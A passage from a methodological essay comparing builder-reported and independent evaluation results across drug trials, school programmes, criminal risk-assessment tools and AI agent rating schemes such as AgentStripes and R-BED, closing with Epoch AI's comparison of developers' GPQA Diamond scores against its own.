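Sterne's position depends on reviewers having another way to find out what a company left out. He wanted them to use trial protocols, trial registries and information held by regulators. By then, some medical journals had been requiring researchers to register trials in advance for about eight years. A support company has no such registry, and usually no regulator holds its test logs. Its choice of tickets is comparable to Merck's choice of naproxen, which was public, except that outsiders can't see which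 tickets the company left out. Bero's argument for a proxy is therefore stronger for builders' AI figures than for drug trials.

Sterne's distinction between a biased result and a biased body of evidence is also harder to apply to AI figures. If a company publishes the best of ten versions, the other nine are like unpublished trials, but the published figure is itself too high. At the symposium, Sterne showed a draft tool for non-randomised studies that would cover this. It included questions on whether researchers were likely to have picked the reported result from several measurements, analyses or subgroups. A reviewer could ask similar questions about versions of a support agent, but could answer them only if the company said how many it had tried. Even in medicine, Sterne said, many reviewers marked the existing item on selective reporting as "unclear", and their ratings of it were unreliable.

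Cochrane has mostly followed Sterne on the tool itself. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2016) set out the revised version in *Revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2.0)*, and Sterne was one of its four editors. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, an article comparing the two versions, lists the new domains as the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatments, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Funding is still not a domain. The old item on selective reporting now covers only the result being assessed, which matches Sterne's complaint that it makes little sense to call one result biased because the same study failed to report another.

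Bero's concern now appears in guidance outside the tool. The Cochrane Handbook has a chapter, *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*, on how funding and researchers' interests may affect a study's design, conduct and reporting. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging systematic reviews, includes an item on whether the reviewers reported who funded the studies they included. The item affects the review's rating, not the ratings of the studies, and according to *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews*, the vast majority of reviews fail it. In 2023, a group that included Sterne published ROB-ME, a tool for judging the bias that missing results cause in a meta-analysis, close to what he had asked for ten years earlier.

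*Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, a 2016 review of published comments on the original tool, found that one of the main criticisms was the lack of an item on funding and conflicts of interest. Some reviewers have added their own item. In 2020, *Endoscopic versus surgical treatment for infected necrotizing pancreatitis* used the revised tool and counted funding as a further possible bias. A 2021 review, *Cell therapy as a treatment of secondary lymphedema*, gave each study a point for having no industry funding or no conflict of interest, out of a maximum of 14.

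Deducting a single point for company funding is hard to defend on either view. The study loses as much as one that fails to mention blinding, and it can offset the loss by reporting something else well. If Bero is right, doing well on other items doesn't remove the bias linked to funding, while Sterne's position implies that the study shouldn't lose the point at all.

### Building independence into the levels

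Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, a registry run from the University of Colorado Boulder, helps schools and local authorities choose programmes for young people, which it rates at three levels. A programme can reach "promising" with one good randomised trial, and "model" with two if the benefits last for at least a year after the programme ends. Developers can reach either level with their own trials. The top level, "model plus", requires at least one high-quality study showing the benefits by researchers who have never belonged to the developer's team and have no financial interest in the programme.

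This is more demanding than having an outsider re-score the company's 430 tickets, because the independent researchers have to run their own study and find the benefit again. The National Academies' *Advances in Prevention Methodology* distinguishes efficacy trials, in which trained researchers usually deliver the programme under ideal conditions, from effectiveness trials, in which the staff who would ordinarily deliver it do so in ordinary settings. A developer's early trials are likely to be efficacy trials, which helps to explain why an independent study is worth asking for. If the benefits shrink when others run the programme, the developer may still have measured them correctly, but under conditions that few schools can match.

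The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, requires a licensed laboratory to carry out the evaluation at every level. Its seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how rigorously evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. From EAL2 to EAL6 the laboratory repeats a sample of the developer's tests, and at EAL7 it repeats all of them, as well as running tests of its own. The developer's results count as evidence but are never enough on their own to earn a product a level. The developer usually pays the laboratory, though, so the arrangement relies on national bodies to supervise the laboratories.

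At the other extreme, open-source maintainers who apply for the Open Source Security Foundation's Best Practices badge certify themselves at all three levels, from passing to gold.

AgentStripes falls between these two. Naik and colleagues, who all work at Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru, give one released version of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. They rate each capability from 0 to 3 and multiply the rating by a credit for the evidence. They then give one stripe for every 12.5 points of the resulting score, which is out of 100. They also cap the number of stripes based on how well the evidence shows the agent's safety behaviours, such as stopping after a set number of steps and reporting its failures.

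The table gives the credits. Its last two columns apply the rules to an imaginary agent that earns the top rating on every capability and has all its evidence at the same level.

| Evidence level | Where the evidence comes from | Credit | Stripes earned by score | Most stripes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Assessors could not assess the capability | 0.00 | – | – |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
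| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | 5 | 2 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | 6 | 4 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can re-run | 0.95 | 7 | 6 |
| E5a | The assessor's own isolated test environment | 1.00 | 7 | 6 |
| E5b | Testing independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 | 7 |

Three capabilities, including having a licence and a way to report security problems, earn 0.90 for code evidence because an assessor could learn nothing more about them by running the agent. This doesn't change the number of stripes in the table.

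Naik and colleagues give E5a and E5b the same credit because the credit reflects only how strongly someone checked a rating, not who checked it. On this view, an assessor who runs the agent in their own test environment has checked it as strongly as an independent laboratory would. Independence affects only the limit, which reserves the seventh stripe for agents whose safety behaviours have been tested by a third party independent of both the developer and the assessor.

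The credits make the source look less important than it is. Evidence from the developer's own runs loses only 15% of its credit. That reduction alone would leave the imaginary agent with six stripes, but the limit takes away two more.

Naik and colleagues also require the assessor to check the developer's runs, because submitting runs is the easiest way to reach three or four stripes. The assessor matches the runs to the exact version of the agent and re-runs a random sample where possible. Runs that fail these checks count only as documentation. These checks are meant to catch fabrication, while other rules deal with honest mistakes. The agent must pass each test at least five times without a failure. To test whether it obeys instructions hidden in outside text, the assessor must use at least 20 attacks that the developer has not worked with. A support company that had tuned its agent on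 its own test tickets could not reuse those tickets to meet such a rule.

The scale grades published test suites more leniently. A suite that outsiders could re-run, but never have, still scores 0.95 and allows six stripes.

Good ratings can also make up for weak evidence, as in the earlier example, where a strong safeguard backed only by documentation slightly outscored an adequate one. The limits keep this from mattering above two stripes, but an agent can earn the first two stripes on documentation alone, because their requirements concern the ratings and not the evidence behind them. In the next version of the method, an agent will need code evidence for all but one of those requirements.

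The AI Assurance Levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise put the depth of outside checking into the levels themselves.

### Recording independence separately

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), sets out a record that an organisation would keep when it decides whether to deploy an AI system. Each important claim about the system gets one of four statuses:

- Supported (bounded) means that adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the stated population, versions, period and conditions.
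- Refuted means that evidence shows the system breaking a required condition.
- Unresolved means that something crucial is inadequate, such as the number of tests, their coverage or their independence.
- Not applicable requires a written justification that others can review.

For a claim about a rate, the organisation must set the acceptable limit before the test. The claim counts as supported only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit.

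Srivastava records the independence of the evidence on a separate scale, from I0 to I3:

| Level | Who produced the evidence | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system | The engineers who wrote the agent |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | A test team under the same manager |
| I2 | An independent function in the same organisation, with its own reporting line | An internal audit department |
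| I3 | An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | An outside laboratory with nothing to gain |

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, evaluators at levels I0 to I2 are all first parties, because they belong to the company that supplies the agent. Srivastava's scale therefore gives a company some credit for separating its testers from its engineers, which AgentStripes doesn't. But it has no obvious place for a retailer that tries the agent on its own tickets before buying, because the retailer is outside the company yet has a commercial stake in the result. A laboratory that hopes for repeat business is just as hard to place.

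Srivastava writes that independence "qualifies evidence; it does not make it correct", so I0 evidence doesn't lower a claim's status by a fixed amount. Independence matters more when somebody decides what to do with the claims. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, the organisation must not deploy the system on I0 evidence alone, and the person who approves the deployment must not own the evaluation. Safeguards have their own scale, from L0 (the safeguard exists) to L3 (an independent party has verified that it works). A team that measures its own safeguard can reach L2 at most.

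Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. The team forces the agent to attempt 25 refunds above its limit, and none goes through. The maximum failure rate, fixed in advance, was 10%, but zero failures in 25 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 13.7%, so the claim that the system blocks such refunds is unresolved. The team then adds a server check that the agent can't bypass, and a reviewer outside the team (I2) runs 60 more attempts. None goes through, which lowers the upper bound to 6.0%, and the claim becomes supported.

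The example doesn't show what independence adds, because when a different person ran the test, the system also had a new safeguard and the test was more than twice as long. An independent reviewer who made only 25 attempts would have got the same 13.7% and left the claim unresolved. On the numbers alone, the team could have met the 10% limit by running 60 attempts itself.

Keeping independence separate avoids the trade-off in AgentStripes, because a good result can't cancel out a weak source. But a reader who sees "supported, I0" has to decide how much to worry about the I0, and the scale doesn't estimate how large the error is likely to be. Evaluation Cards, a format for reporting AI test results, similarly label results by party.

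### The best grade a builder can earn alone

The schemes grade different things, so their levels are not equivalent. But the schemes can be compared by the highest level a builder could reach in each with excellent evidence that no outside party produced or checked.

| Scheme | Best outcome on the builder's own evidence | What an independent party adds |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | High, for a body of randomised trials | No higher level, though sponsorship can raise suspicion of unpublished results |
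| Cochrane's revised tool | Low risk of bias | No better rating |
| PROBAST+AI | Low risk of bias | No better rating |
| Blueprints | Model | Model plus |
| Common Criteria | No level | All seven levels |
| AgentStripes | 6 of 7 stripes | The seventh stripe |
| R-BED | Supported, with I0 recorded beside it | Evidence that allows deployment where severe harm is possible, and L3 for safeguards |

Except for the Common Criteria, which give a product no level until a laboratory has evaluated it, none of these schemes gives a result its lowest grade just because the builder produced it. Where the source does affect the grade, it does so at or near the top of the scale. That makes sense if a high grade means that a large error is unlikely, because a reader who has only the builder's account can seldom rule one out. This doesn't support giving the 78% a very low grade merely because the company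 measured it.

The rating for the 78% result could still fall several levels for other reasons. A GRADE assessor might lower it for indirectness if the tickets were all about orders and refunds, and for risk of bias if the scorers knew which system they were scoring. The same reductions would apply if an independent laboratory had run the test.

### How far the AI scales have been tested

GRADE and the Cochrane tools have had many users and critics outside the groups that wrote them. AgentStripes and R-BED both date from 2026, and only their own authors have assessed them. Neither is calibrated, meaning nobody has compared its levels with how often the graded claims turn out to be right.

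Naik and colleagues set the credits, weights and limits without consulting outside experts, then applied the method to 30 public agent repositories, using three language-model judges for each. All the judges came from one model family, and no human rated the agents for comparison. The team also revised its rules after seeing results. Under the earlier rules, 26 repositories had one stripe and four had two. Under the final rules, the team reports the lower end of the range when judges haven't seen enough to decide. This left nine repositories with no stripes, 20 with one and one with two.

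When a new panel repeated the assessment with the same files, 27 of the 30 repositories got the same level. When the panel and, in most cases, the selection of files changed, only 11 of 22 did. The team found that whenever the judges couldn't assess a safety or basic requirement, the cause was material in the repository that they hadn't seen. A low level could therefore reflect which files the assessor chose, much as a high resolution rate can reflect which tickets a company chose to test.

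When the team varied the credits, weights and other settings together, nearly all the change in the final levels came from the method's minimum safety ratings. Loosening the safety requirement by one point changed the level of 13 of the 30 repositories. So the exact gap between a credit of 0.85 for a developer's runs and 1.00 for outside testing may matter less than where the team set the minimum ratings.

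The trial also produced no evidence above E2, because the team read code and documentation but ran none of the agents. Nobody has yet used the higher levels, where independence counts and the scale separates a developer's runs from a published suite, an assessor's test or an independent test.

R-BED has not been tried. Srivastava describes it as a specification, works through the refund agent example with invented numbers and a script that recalculates them, and states that its author is not independent of the method. On R-BED's own scale, the evidence for it would be I0. One of the seven hypotheses that Srivastava lists for others to test is that independent testers find failures that a team's own testing misses. The rules that restrict self-assessed evidence depend on that hypothesis, which Srivastava has not tested.

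## Builder-run and independent studies compared in medicine, education and criminology

Researchers in education, criminology and medicine have tested a hypothesis similar to R-BED's about independent testers by comparing developers' studies of their own products with independent studies. The developers' results usually look better, and education researchers call the difference the "developer effect". They disagree about its causes, which matter for grading because some would make a published figure wrong, while others would make it right only when the developer is in charge.

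### The same school programme, studied by both sides

A study of a teaching programme usually compares students who used it with students who didn't. Researchers report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average test scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This lets them combine studies that used different tests.

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education archive of research meant to help schools choose products. They counted a study as a developer's if the developer had conducted it or paid for it. Among studies of the same programme, the average effect was 1.7 times as large in developers' studies as in independent ones.

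Comparing studies of the same programme addresses the objection that developers with good products may be the ones who pay for research. The team also adjusted for other features of the studies and programmes that could affect the results. The gap remained even though the clearinghouse's reviewers had already screened the studies for quality of research design.

The published ratio of 1.7 may be less precise than it looks. According to The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, the draft that Wolf presented at a conference in March 2019 covered 73 developers' studies and 96 independent ones, but only 18 reading and maths programmes had both kinds. For those 18, the developers' studies tended to find gains 80% larger than the independent ones did. If the published ratio rests on a similar number of programmes, a few unusual ones could change it noticeably.

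The draft also put a study in the developer group when the company had hired an outside researcher to do it, so the comparison can't show whether hiring an outsider reduces the gap. A support company that paid a consultant to test its agent would be in the same group as one that ran the test itself.

One possible cause of the gap between developers' and independent results is that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing findings, and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of this. A government or foundation that funds a study expects a report whatever the result, but a company that commissions one can decide not to release it. Wolf suggested to The Hechinger Report that a developer may "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away." She thought there were some cases of fraud but didn't blame fraud for the whole gap. In her view, developers believe in their products and want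 a study that shows them at their best.

If withheld results caused the whole gap, every published study could be well run, and a grader inspecting them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Other causes would leave traces. At the same conference, reading specialist Timothy Shanahan recalled a study that dropped struggling students from the programme group if they didn't finish but kept similar students in the comparison group, which raised the programme's average. The support company would do much the same if it threw out the garbled tickets that its agent was bound to fail. A reader can sometimes find such exclusions in a study's fine print.

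### Who writes the test

*Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, a page of research summaries from the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, includes a 2016 analysis by Cheung and Slavin of 645 studies of educational programmes in reading, maths and science. Effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents. These features probably overlap, so multiplying the ratios would exaggerate their combined effect.

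In 2011, Slavin and Madden examined tests of material that only the programme group had been taught. If a vocabulary programme teaches 40 words, a test of those words may show a large gain and a general reading test almost none, and both scores can be accurate. The What Works Clearinghouse averaged the two kinds of test together, while the Best Evidence Encyclopedia left out tests of material that the comparison group never saw.

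A test written for a programme can still be a good one. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, describe a trade-off. A researcher's own test may fit the programme's goals so closely that the result is a poor guide to results on other tests, while an independent test may fit them so loosely that it misses a real benefit.

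Gilbert and Soland then examined students' answers to individual questions to look for the reason for the gap. They had 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials, in countries from Liberia to the Netherlands. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on tests written by the trials' own researchers than on other tests. One possible reason is that a programme raises scores a great deal on a few questions that match its lessons and hardly at all on the rest. Effects were larger where a programme's benefit varied more from question to question, but accounting for this reduced the gap only to 0.12. The tests' internal consistency and the spread of difficulty among their questions didn't predict the size of the effects. When Gilbert and Soland couldn't tell who had written a test, they assumed the trial's researchers had, so some tests may be mislabelled.

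This gap is not the same as the developer effect, because the person who writes a study's test doesn't necessarily own the programme. But the choice of measure can be linked to a doubling of the result, which is about as large as the developer effect. The support company's rule for what counts as "resolved" plays the same role as a school programme's test.

### Tools that predict reoffending

An effect size compares two groups of people, whereas the 78% is the share of cases on which one system succeeded. The closest match outside AI is research on the tools that courts, prisons and hospitals use to judge how likely someone is to be violent or commit another crime. Staff score a person on a list of factors, the tool puts the person in a risk category, and researchers later check who reoffended. The tools' designers can earn money from manuals, training and work as expert witnesses.

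Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, analysed 83 studies of nine common tools, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flagged someone who went on to reoffend divided by the odds that it flagged someone who didn't. A tool that guessed at random would score 1. In the main analysis, studies with one of the tool's designers as an author had a ratio of 6.22 (95% interval 4.68 to 8.26), compared with 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) for independent studies.

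A tool that flags half of the people who don't reoffend would flag about 75% of those who do if its ratio were 3.08, and about 86% if it were 6.22.

The headline result is based on only 12 samples from designers' studies, out of 104 in total. The next table breaks the result down. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if no real difference existed, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

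| Studies compared | Designers' studies | Independent studies | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 6.22 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| All tools, counting translators as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 0.13 |
| Tools that use a fixed scoring formula | 5.38 | 2.56 | 0.11 |
| Tools that guide a professional's judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 | 0.26 |
| Journal articles only | 6.13 | 3.09 | 0.04 |

The gap is similar in size for both types of tool, though neither comparison is conclusive by itself. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as specific to journal articles, but only two of the designers' samples came from other sources, which is too few to tell whether it is.

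A bigger problem is that the result depends on who counts as flagged. The main analysis counted people rated moderate or high risk. When the team counted only those rated high risk, it found no clear evidence of a designer effect (p = 0.31). Designers' studies probably do show better results, but "twice as accurate" is not a settled figure.

The team checked whether designers' studies looked better because the research was better. The gap remained after the team adjusted separately for whether the study followed people forward in time, how well the raters agreed, and whether the raters had trained on the tool. But many studies didn't report these details, and training was mentioned for only about a third of the samples. When the team adjusted instead for the type of offence and the age and ethnicity of the people assessed, the evidence for the gap weakened to p = 0.08. Designers may therefore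 have tended to test their tools on the kinds of people they had built them for, as a company might test a refund agent on refund tickets.

Of the 83 studies, 25 had an author who had designed or translated the tool being tested. None of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked authors to declare such conflicts. To take this into account, a grader would have had to compare the names on the paper with those on the tool's manual.

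Earlier reviews had disagreed. One found higher accuracy in designers' studies of three tools. Two later reviews found similar accuracy whoever did the research. The designers of two of the three tools wrote one of these reviews, and the other was a master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools. Singh and colleagues objected that neither had used a formal statistical test of the difference. A handful of reviews is too few to conclude that designers are also worse at detecting the effect, but it is a concern that tool designers wrote or supervised both reviews that found no effect.

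A later review by Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, covered 36 studies but limited its main analysis to independent studies with more than 500 people. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 16 studies that qualified had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75. Small studies and studies involving a tool's developers typically reported higher AUCs. For Static-99, a tool for sexual offences, the highest AUC came from a small study with developers among its authors, so it is unclear how much sample size and developer involvement each contributed to the score.

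Excluding the developers' studies left 27 of the 36 studies but only 177,711 of the 597,665 people, about 30%. Only the developers had tested two of the tools, OASys in the UK and ORAS in the US, so there was no independent evidence about either. Fazel and colleagues explain that government agencies fund most of this research, and many of these agencies commission the developers to do it.

Independence also didn't guarantee good methods. Using the original PROBAST, the team rated 14 of the 16 independent studies at high risk of bias. Many of the American studies had crime records from only one state, so they missed anyone who reoffended after moving to another. Developers could reasonably object if a grader automatically ranked these studies above their own work.

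### Industry-sponsored drug trials

Medicine has the largest literature on the subject. Singh and colleagues call the evidence that industry-sponsored trials are more likely to report positive findings "consistent and robust". The most thorough summary is a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, updated in 2017. It covers 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies sponsored by others.

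Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product's benefits 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. This ratio compares how often results were favourable, not how large the benefits were, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7 from education. Nineteen papers compared the size of the benefits, but they reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine them.

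Lundh and colleagues then checked whether ordinary weaknesses in the trials explained the difference. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients, hiding the next allocation from the staff enrolling them, following patients up or reporting all their outcomes, and they were better at blinding. The researchers concluded that the standard risk-of-bias items can't explain the difference.

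Bero, who wanted Cochrane to count funding as a source of bias, co-wrote the review. Its finding is also consistent with Sterne's position, because a sponsor's choice of comparison drug and its unpublished trials would both make results more favourable even if the published trials had no flaws. Whether Bero or Sterne is right, a scale that grades only how a team designed and ran its study would miss the difference in results. In education, the gap likewise appeared among studies that had already passed the clearinghouse's checks.

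Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies. Readers can guard against this by relying on a report's numbers instead of its summary.

### Better delivery or biased analysis

Criminologists have argued longest about why evaluators who help run a programme find larger effects. Of 50 meta-analyses of crime-reduction programmes published by 2005, 12 had tested whether effects were larger when the evaluator was more involved in running the programme, and 11 of those found that they were. A further analysis of 300 randomised trials found the same pattern. But among 42 studies of police strategies such as extra patrols in high-crime streets, closely involved researchers did not find larger effects.

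On what criminologists call the high fidelity view, the developer's trial gets better results because the programme works better there. The developer trains the staff well and notices when they cut corners. On the cynical view, the programme works no better when the developer runs it, and the better results come from a conflict of interest, financial or ideological, that affects how the developer analyses and reports the trial. A developer who tries several reasonable analyses and believes the most encouraging one would produce the same gap without committing fraud.

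Suppose the company connects the support agent to a client's order system, rewrites the client's help pages and gets 78%. On the high fidelity view, that figure is correct for clients who get the same attention, but a retailer that installs the agent without that help might get 65%. On the cynical view, 78% was too high even for the first client. The retailer would be disappointed either way, but better instructions would help only if the high fidelity view is right.

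Manuel Eisner, a criminologist at Cambridge, argued in 2009 that the evidence did not rule out the cynical view, that conflicts of interest inflate developers' results. He pointed to four prevention programmes, including one on parenting and one against bullying, that had looked effective in their developers' trials but not in independent ones. If better delivery explained the difference, a programme should work better when staff follow it more faithfully. But independent evaluators found that one of the four, Reconnecting Youth, which is meant to keep teenagers in school and off drugs, increased harmful behaviour, and did more harm where staff followed it more closely. However, the developers' original study of Reconnecting Youth was not randomised, so a weak design could explain its good result without any conflict of interest.

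Other evidence makes the high fidelity view plausible, at least for risk tools. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of tools for judging whether someone may commit extremist violence. In research settings, two people who rated the same case usually agreed, with kappa scores of 0.76 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. In one of the two studies of staff using a tool in their ordinary work, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. The review didn't compare designers with other researchers, but it suggests that a tool can become less consistent when people other than specialists use it, which would lower its accuracy without anyone misreporting anything.

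Teams can also overstate results for programmes they didn't invent. In January 2007 Swiss researchers announced that a parenting course and a school course had made children less aggressive, healthier and less likely to smoke. They had randomly assigned 84 school classes, with 1,423 children, to one course, the other, both or neither. Eisner (2007), in *What Evidence for Prevention*, recalculated the effects from the team's own tables. Across 27 comparisons the average effect was −0.04, slightly in favour of the children who had taken neither course. Only two comparisons were statistically significant, one in each direction, which is about what chance would produce.

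Eisner suspected that the team had misread the output of its statistical analysis. He could recalculate the results and find the mistake because the team had published averages and standard deviations for most of its outcomes and had given him an unpublished report with more. The team had not invented either course, so a rule that marked down only developers' evaluations would not have applied to this report.

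David Olds, who has run randomised trials of his own programme of home visits by nurses, replied to Eisner on behalf of developers in *In Support of Disciplined Passion* (2009). He argued that Eisner had paid too little attention to how hard it is to develop a programme and then make it work with different people, communities and organisations. He proposed higher reporting standards for trials, better peer review and better training for researchers. He also worried that suspicion would put off young researchers who want both to solve a social problem and to test their solutions rigorously.

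Most of these remedies would help whichever view is right, because a full report lets readers check both the delivery and the analysis. But Olds's main argument does little to reassure buyers, since most will have to run the programme without its developer.

### Bias among independent evaluators

Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang, who had run trials of restorative justice, thought Eisner's argument was one-sided because he looked for bias only among developers and only in favour of success. An independent evaluator may come to see a popular programme as a target, much as a journalist may set out to bring down a public figure. A finding that something doesn't work can also attract more attention than a finding that it does.

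Their example was the Kansas City patrol experiment of the 1970s, whose independent evaluators announced that the amount of police patrol made no difference to crime. According to Sherman, the data showed substantial effects on robbery, but with only 15 patrol areas the differences weren't statistically significant. He and a colleague later ran a trial with 110 high-crime locations and found that the amount of patrol did make a difference. The Kansas City experiment is a good example of an independent study misleading people for years, but a weaker example of hostility, because even an evaluator who hoped the patrols would work could mistake "we couldn't detect an effect" for "there is no effect".

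Sherman and Strang also had a counterexample from their own work on restorative justice conferences, in which an offender meets the victim, usually with friends or family present, to discuss the harm and agree how to repair it. They had designed or directed 12 randomised trials of these conferences. They analysed the four Canberra trials themselves and found no average effect on reconvictions over the next two years. Independent evaluators analysed the other eight, seven in the UK and one in Indianapolis, and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations in favour of the conferences (95% interval 0.09 to 0.29). In the seven UK trials, offenders assigned to a conference had 27% fewer reconvictions.

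The developers had also looked harder for harm. They found that arrests of Aboriginal offenders in Canberra rose by more than 300% after assignment to a conference, but not after prosecution in court. None of the independent evaluators reported checking for such a difference.

The example shows that developers don't always get better results, but Eisner hadn't claimed that they always do, and the two sets of trials differed in other ways. The Canberra trials used conferences instead of prosecution, while most of the others used them in addition to it. The Canberra police also delivered the programme less reliably. The independent evaluation in the UK was not entirely independent, because Sherman read a draft of evaluator Joanna Shapland's final report and recommended an analysis of how often people were reconvicted instead of whether they were. Shapland added it, and it showed the statistically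 significant benefit.

Sherman and Strang mention that exchange themselves to show how hard it is to label a study. In Canberra, Sherman told the police that he was the independent evaluator, while he and Strang pressed officers to refer more cases, tried to improve how the programme ran and wrote progress reports with a prominent advocate of restorative justice. Almost none of this had appeared in their published reports, and they could reasonably count as either evaluators or developers. If a reviewer counts them as evaluators, the counterexample no longer holds, because no developer-run trials are left to compare. Similar doubts could affect any of the averages above, since reviewers usually have to rely on what authors disclose.

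The review of sentencing tools also shows that outsiders can have a stake. It compares the older tools with better ones such as OxRec, which had an AUC of 0.76 in a new population. That figure comes from a study that both developed and tested OxRec, with Fazel as first author. The researchers set aside other developers' studies but relied on a developer's own figure for the tool they held up as better. Their criticisms of the older tools may still be correct, but they had a stake in the comparison. Similarly, a rival company that tests the AI support agent did not build it and may be an expert tester, but it gains if the agent does badly.

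### From an average gap to one figure

An average gap doesn't show how far off any one figure is. Suppose independent studies of ten school programmes all find an effect of 0.10, which is also the true effect. Six of the developers also get 0.10, and the other four get 0.275. The developers' average is then 0.17, or 1.7 times the independent average. Dividing every developer's figure by 1.7 would make all ten wrong, because it would cut the six accurate ones to 0.06 and leave the other four too high at 0.16.

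The independent average may also be wrong. If outsiders deliver a programme badly or use a test that misses its benefits, their estimate is too low, which accounts for part of the gap. A ratio of 1.7 could arise because independent researchers are exactly right and developers overstate by 70%, or because developers overstate by 30% and independent researchers understate by about 24%.

The ratio also can't be applied directly to a success rate, because the 1.7 applies to the difference between a programme group and a comparison group. Dividing 78% by 1.7 gives 46%, but that figure is meaningless. The company's claim would be more comparable if it said that its new agent resolved 78% of tickets and its old one 60%. Dividing that 18-point gain by 1.7 leaves about 11 points, which would put the new agent at 71%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that a ratio from reading and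 maths programmes holds for software.

Some of the likely causes, such as withheld results and tests that suit the product, also apply readily to AI. Repeating a test is also much easier for a software company than for a school publisher. A school trial can take a year, while an agent can work through 430 tickets many times in a week, so the company has more chances to report a lucky result. No clearinghouse screens a vendor's claims before publication.

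Differences in delivery may matter less for AI. Teachers vary in how closely they follow a lesson plan, but two clients who run the same version of an agent with the same settings get the same software. They still have to connect it to their own records and write their own help pages, so the high fidelity view could still apply to some extent.

This research supports setting the average bias in a builder's figure above zero in the error model. It is much less useful for estimating how widely the bias varies between builders. In the risk-tool studies, for example, the designers' results varied about as much as chance alone would produce, while 82% of the variation among the independent results reflected real differences between studies. A reader who had seen only the designers' studies would have underestimated how much a tool's accuracy changes from place to place.

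## AI developers' reported scores compared with outside measurements

Comparing a developer's figure with an outsider's is simpler for AI models than for school programmes or drugs, because an outsider can give the same questions to the same model soon after its release. If developers' scores are still higher, the cause is probably how they ran the test, which version they tested or which results they published.

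### Eight scores on one science test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of leading AI models, compared its scores on GPQA Diamond with those reported by eight developers. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each developer, Epoch AI used the best-performing model it had tested. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

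| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
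| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference is larger than one standard error. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own, "suggesting that systematic over-estimation is rare."

The comparison could detect only fairly large errors, though. Under the usual 5% test, a reported score counts as a mismatch only if it differs from the outside score by at least about two standard errors, or 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If a developer overstated its score by 3 points and the standard error was 2.7 points, the test would flag the error only about one time in five.

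One of the eight scores was also not the developer's own, because Mistral hadn't published a GPQA result and Epoch AI used another evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Of the other seven, six are higher than the outside score, and the average difference is 1.1 points. If developers had no tendency to overstate, six or more of seven would come out higher about 6% of the time. The average has a standard error of about 1 point, so the true average gap could plausibly be from −1 to 3 points, which is compatible with a small overstatement or none, but not with a large one.

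The standard errors probably overstate the uncertainty in the comparison. DeepSeek R1's standard error of 3.2 points matches what the ordinary formula gives for a score of 71.7% on 198 randomly drawn questions. That formula mostly accounts for chance in which questions are on the test, but both parties presumably used the same questions. Comparing their answers question by question would detect smaller gaps between the scores. An outsider would need the developer's individual answers as well as its score to do this.

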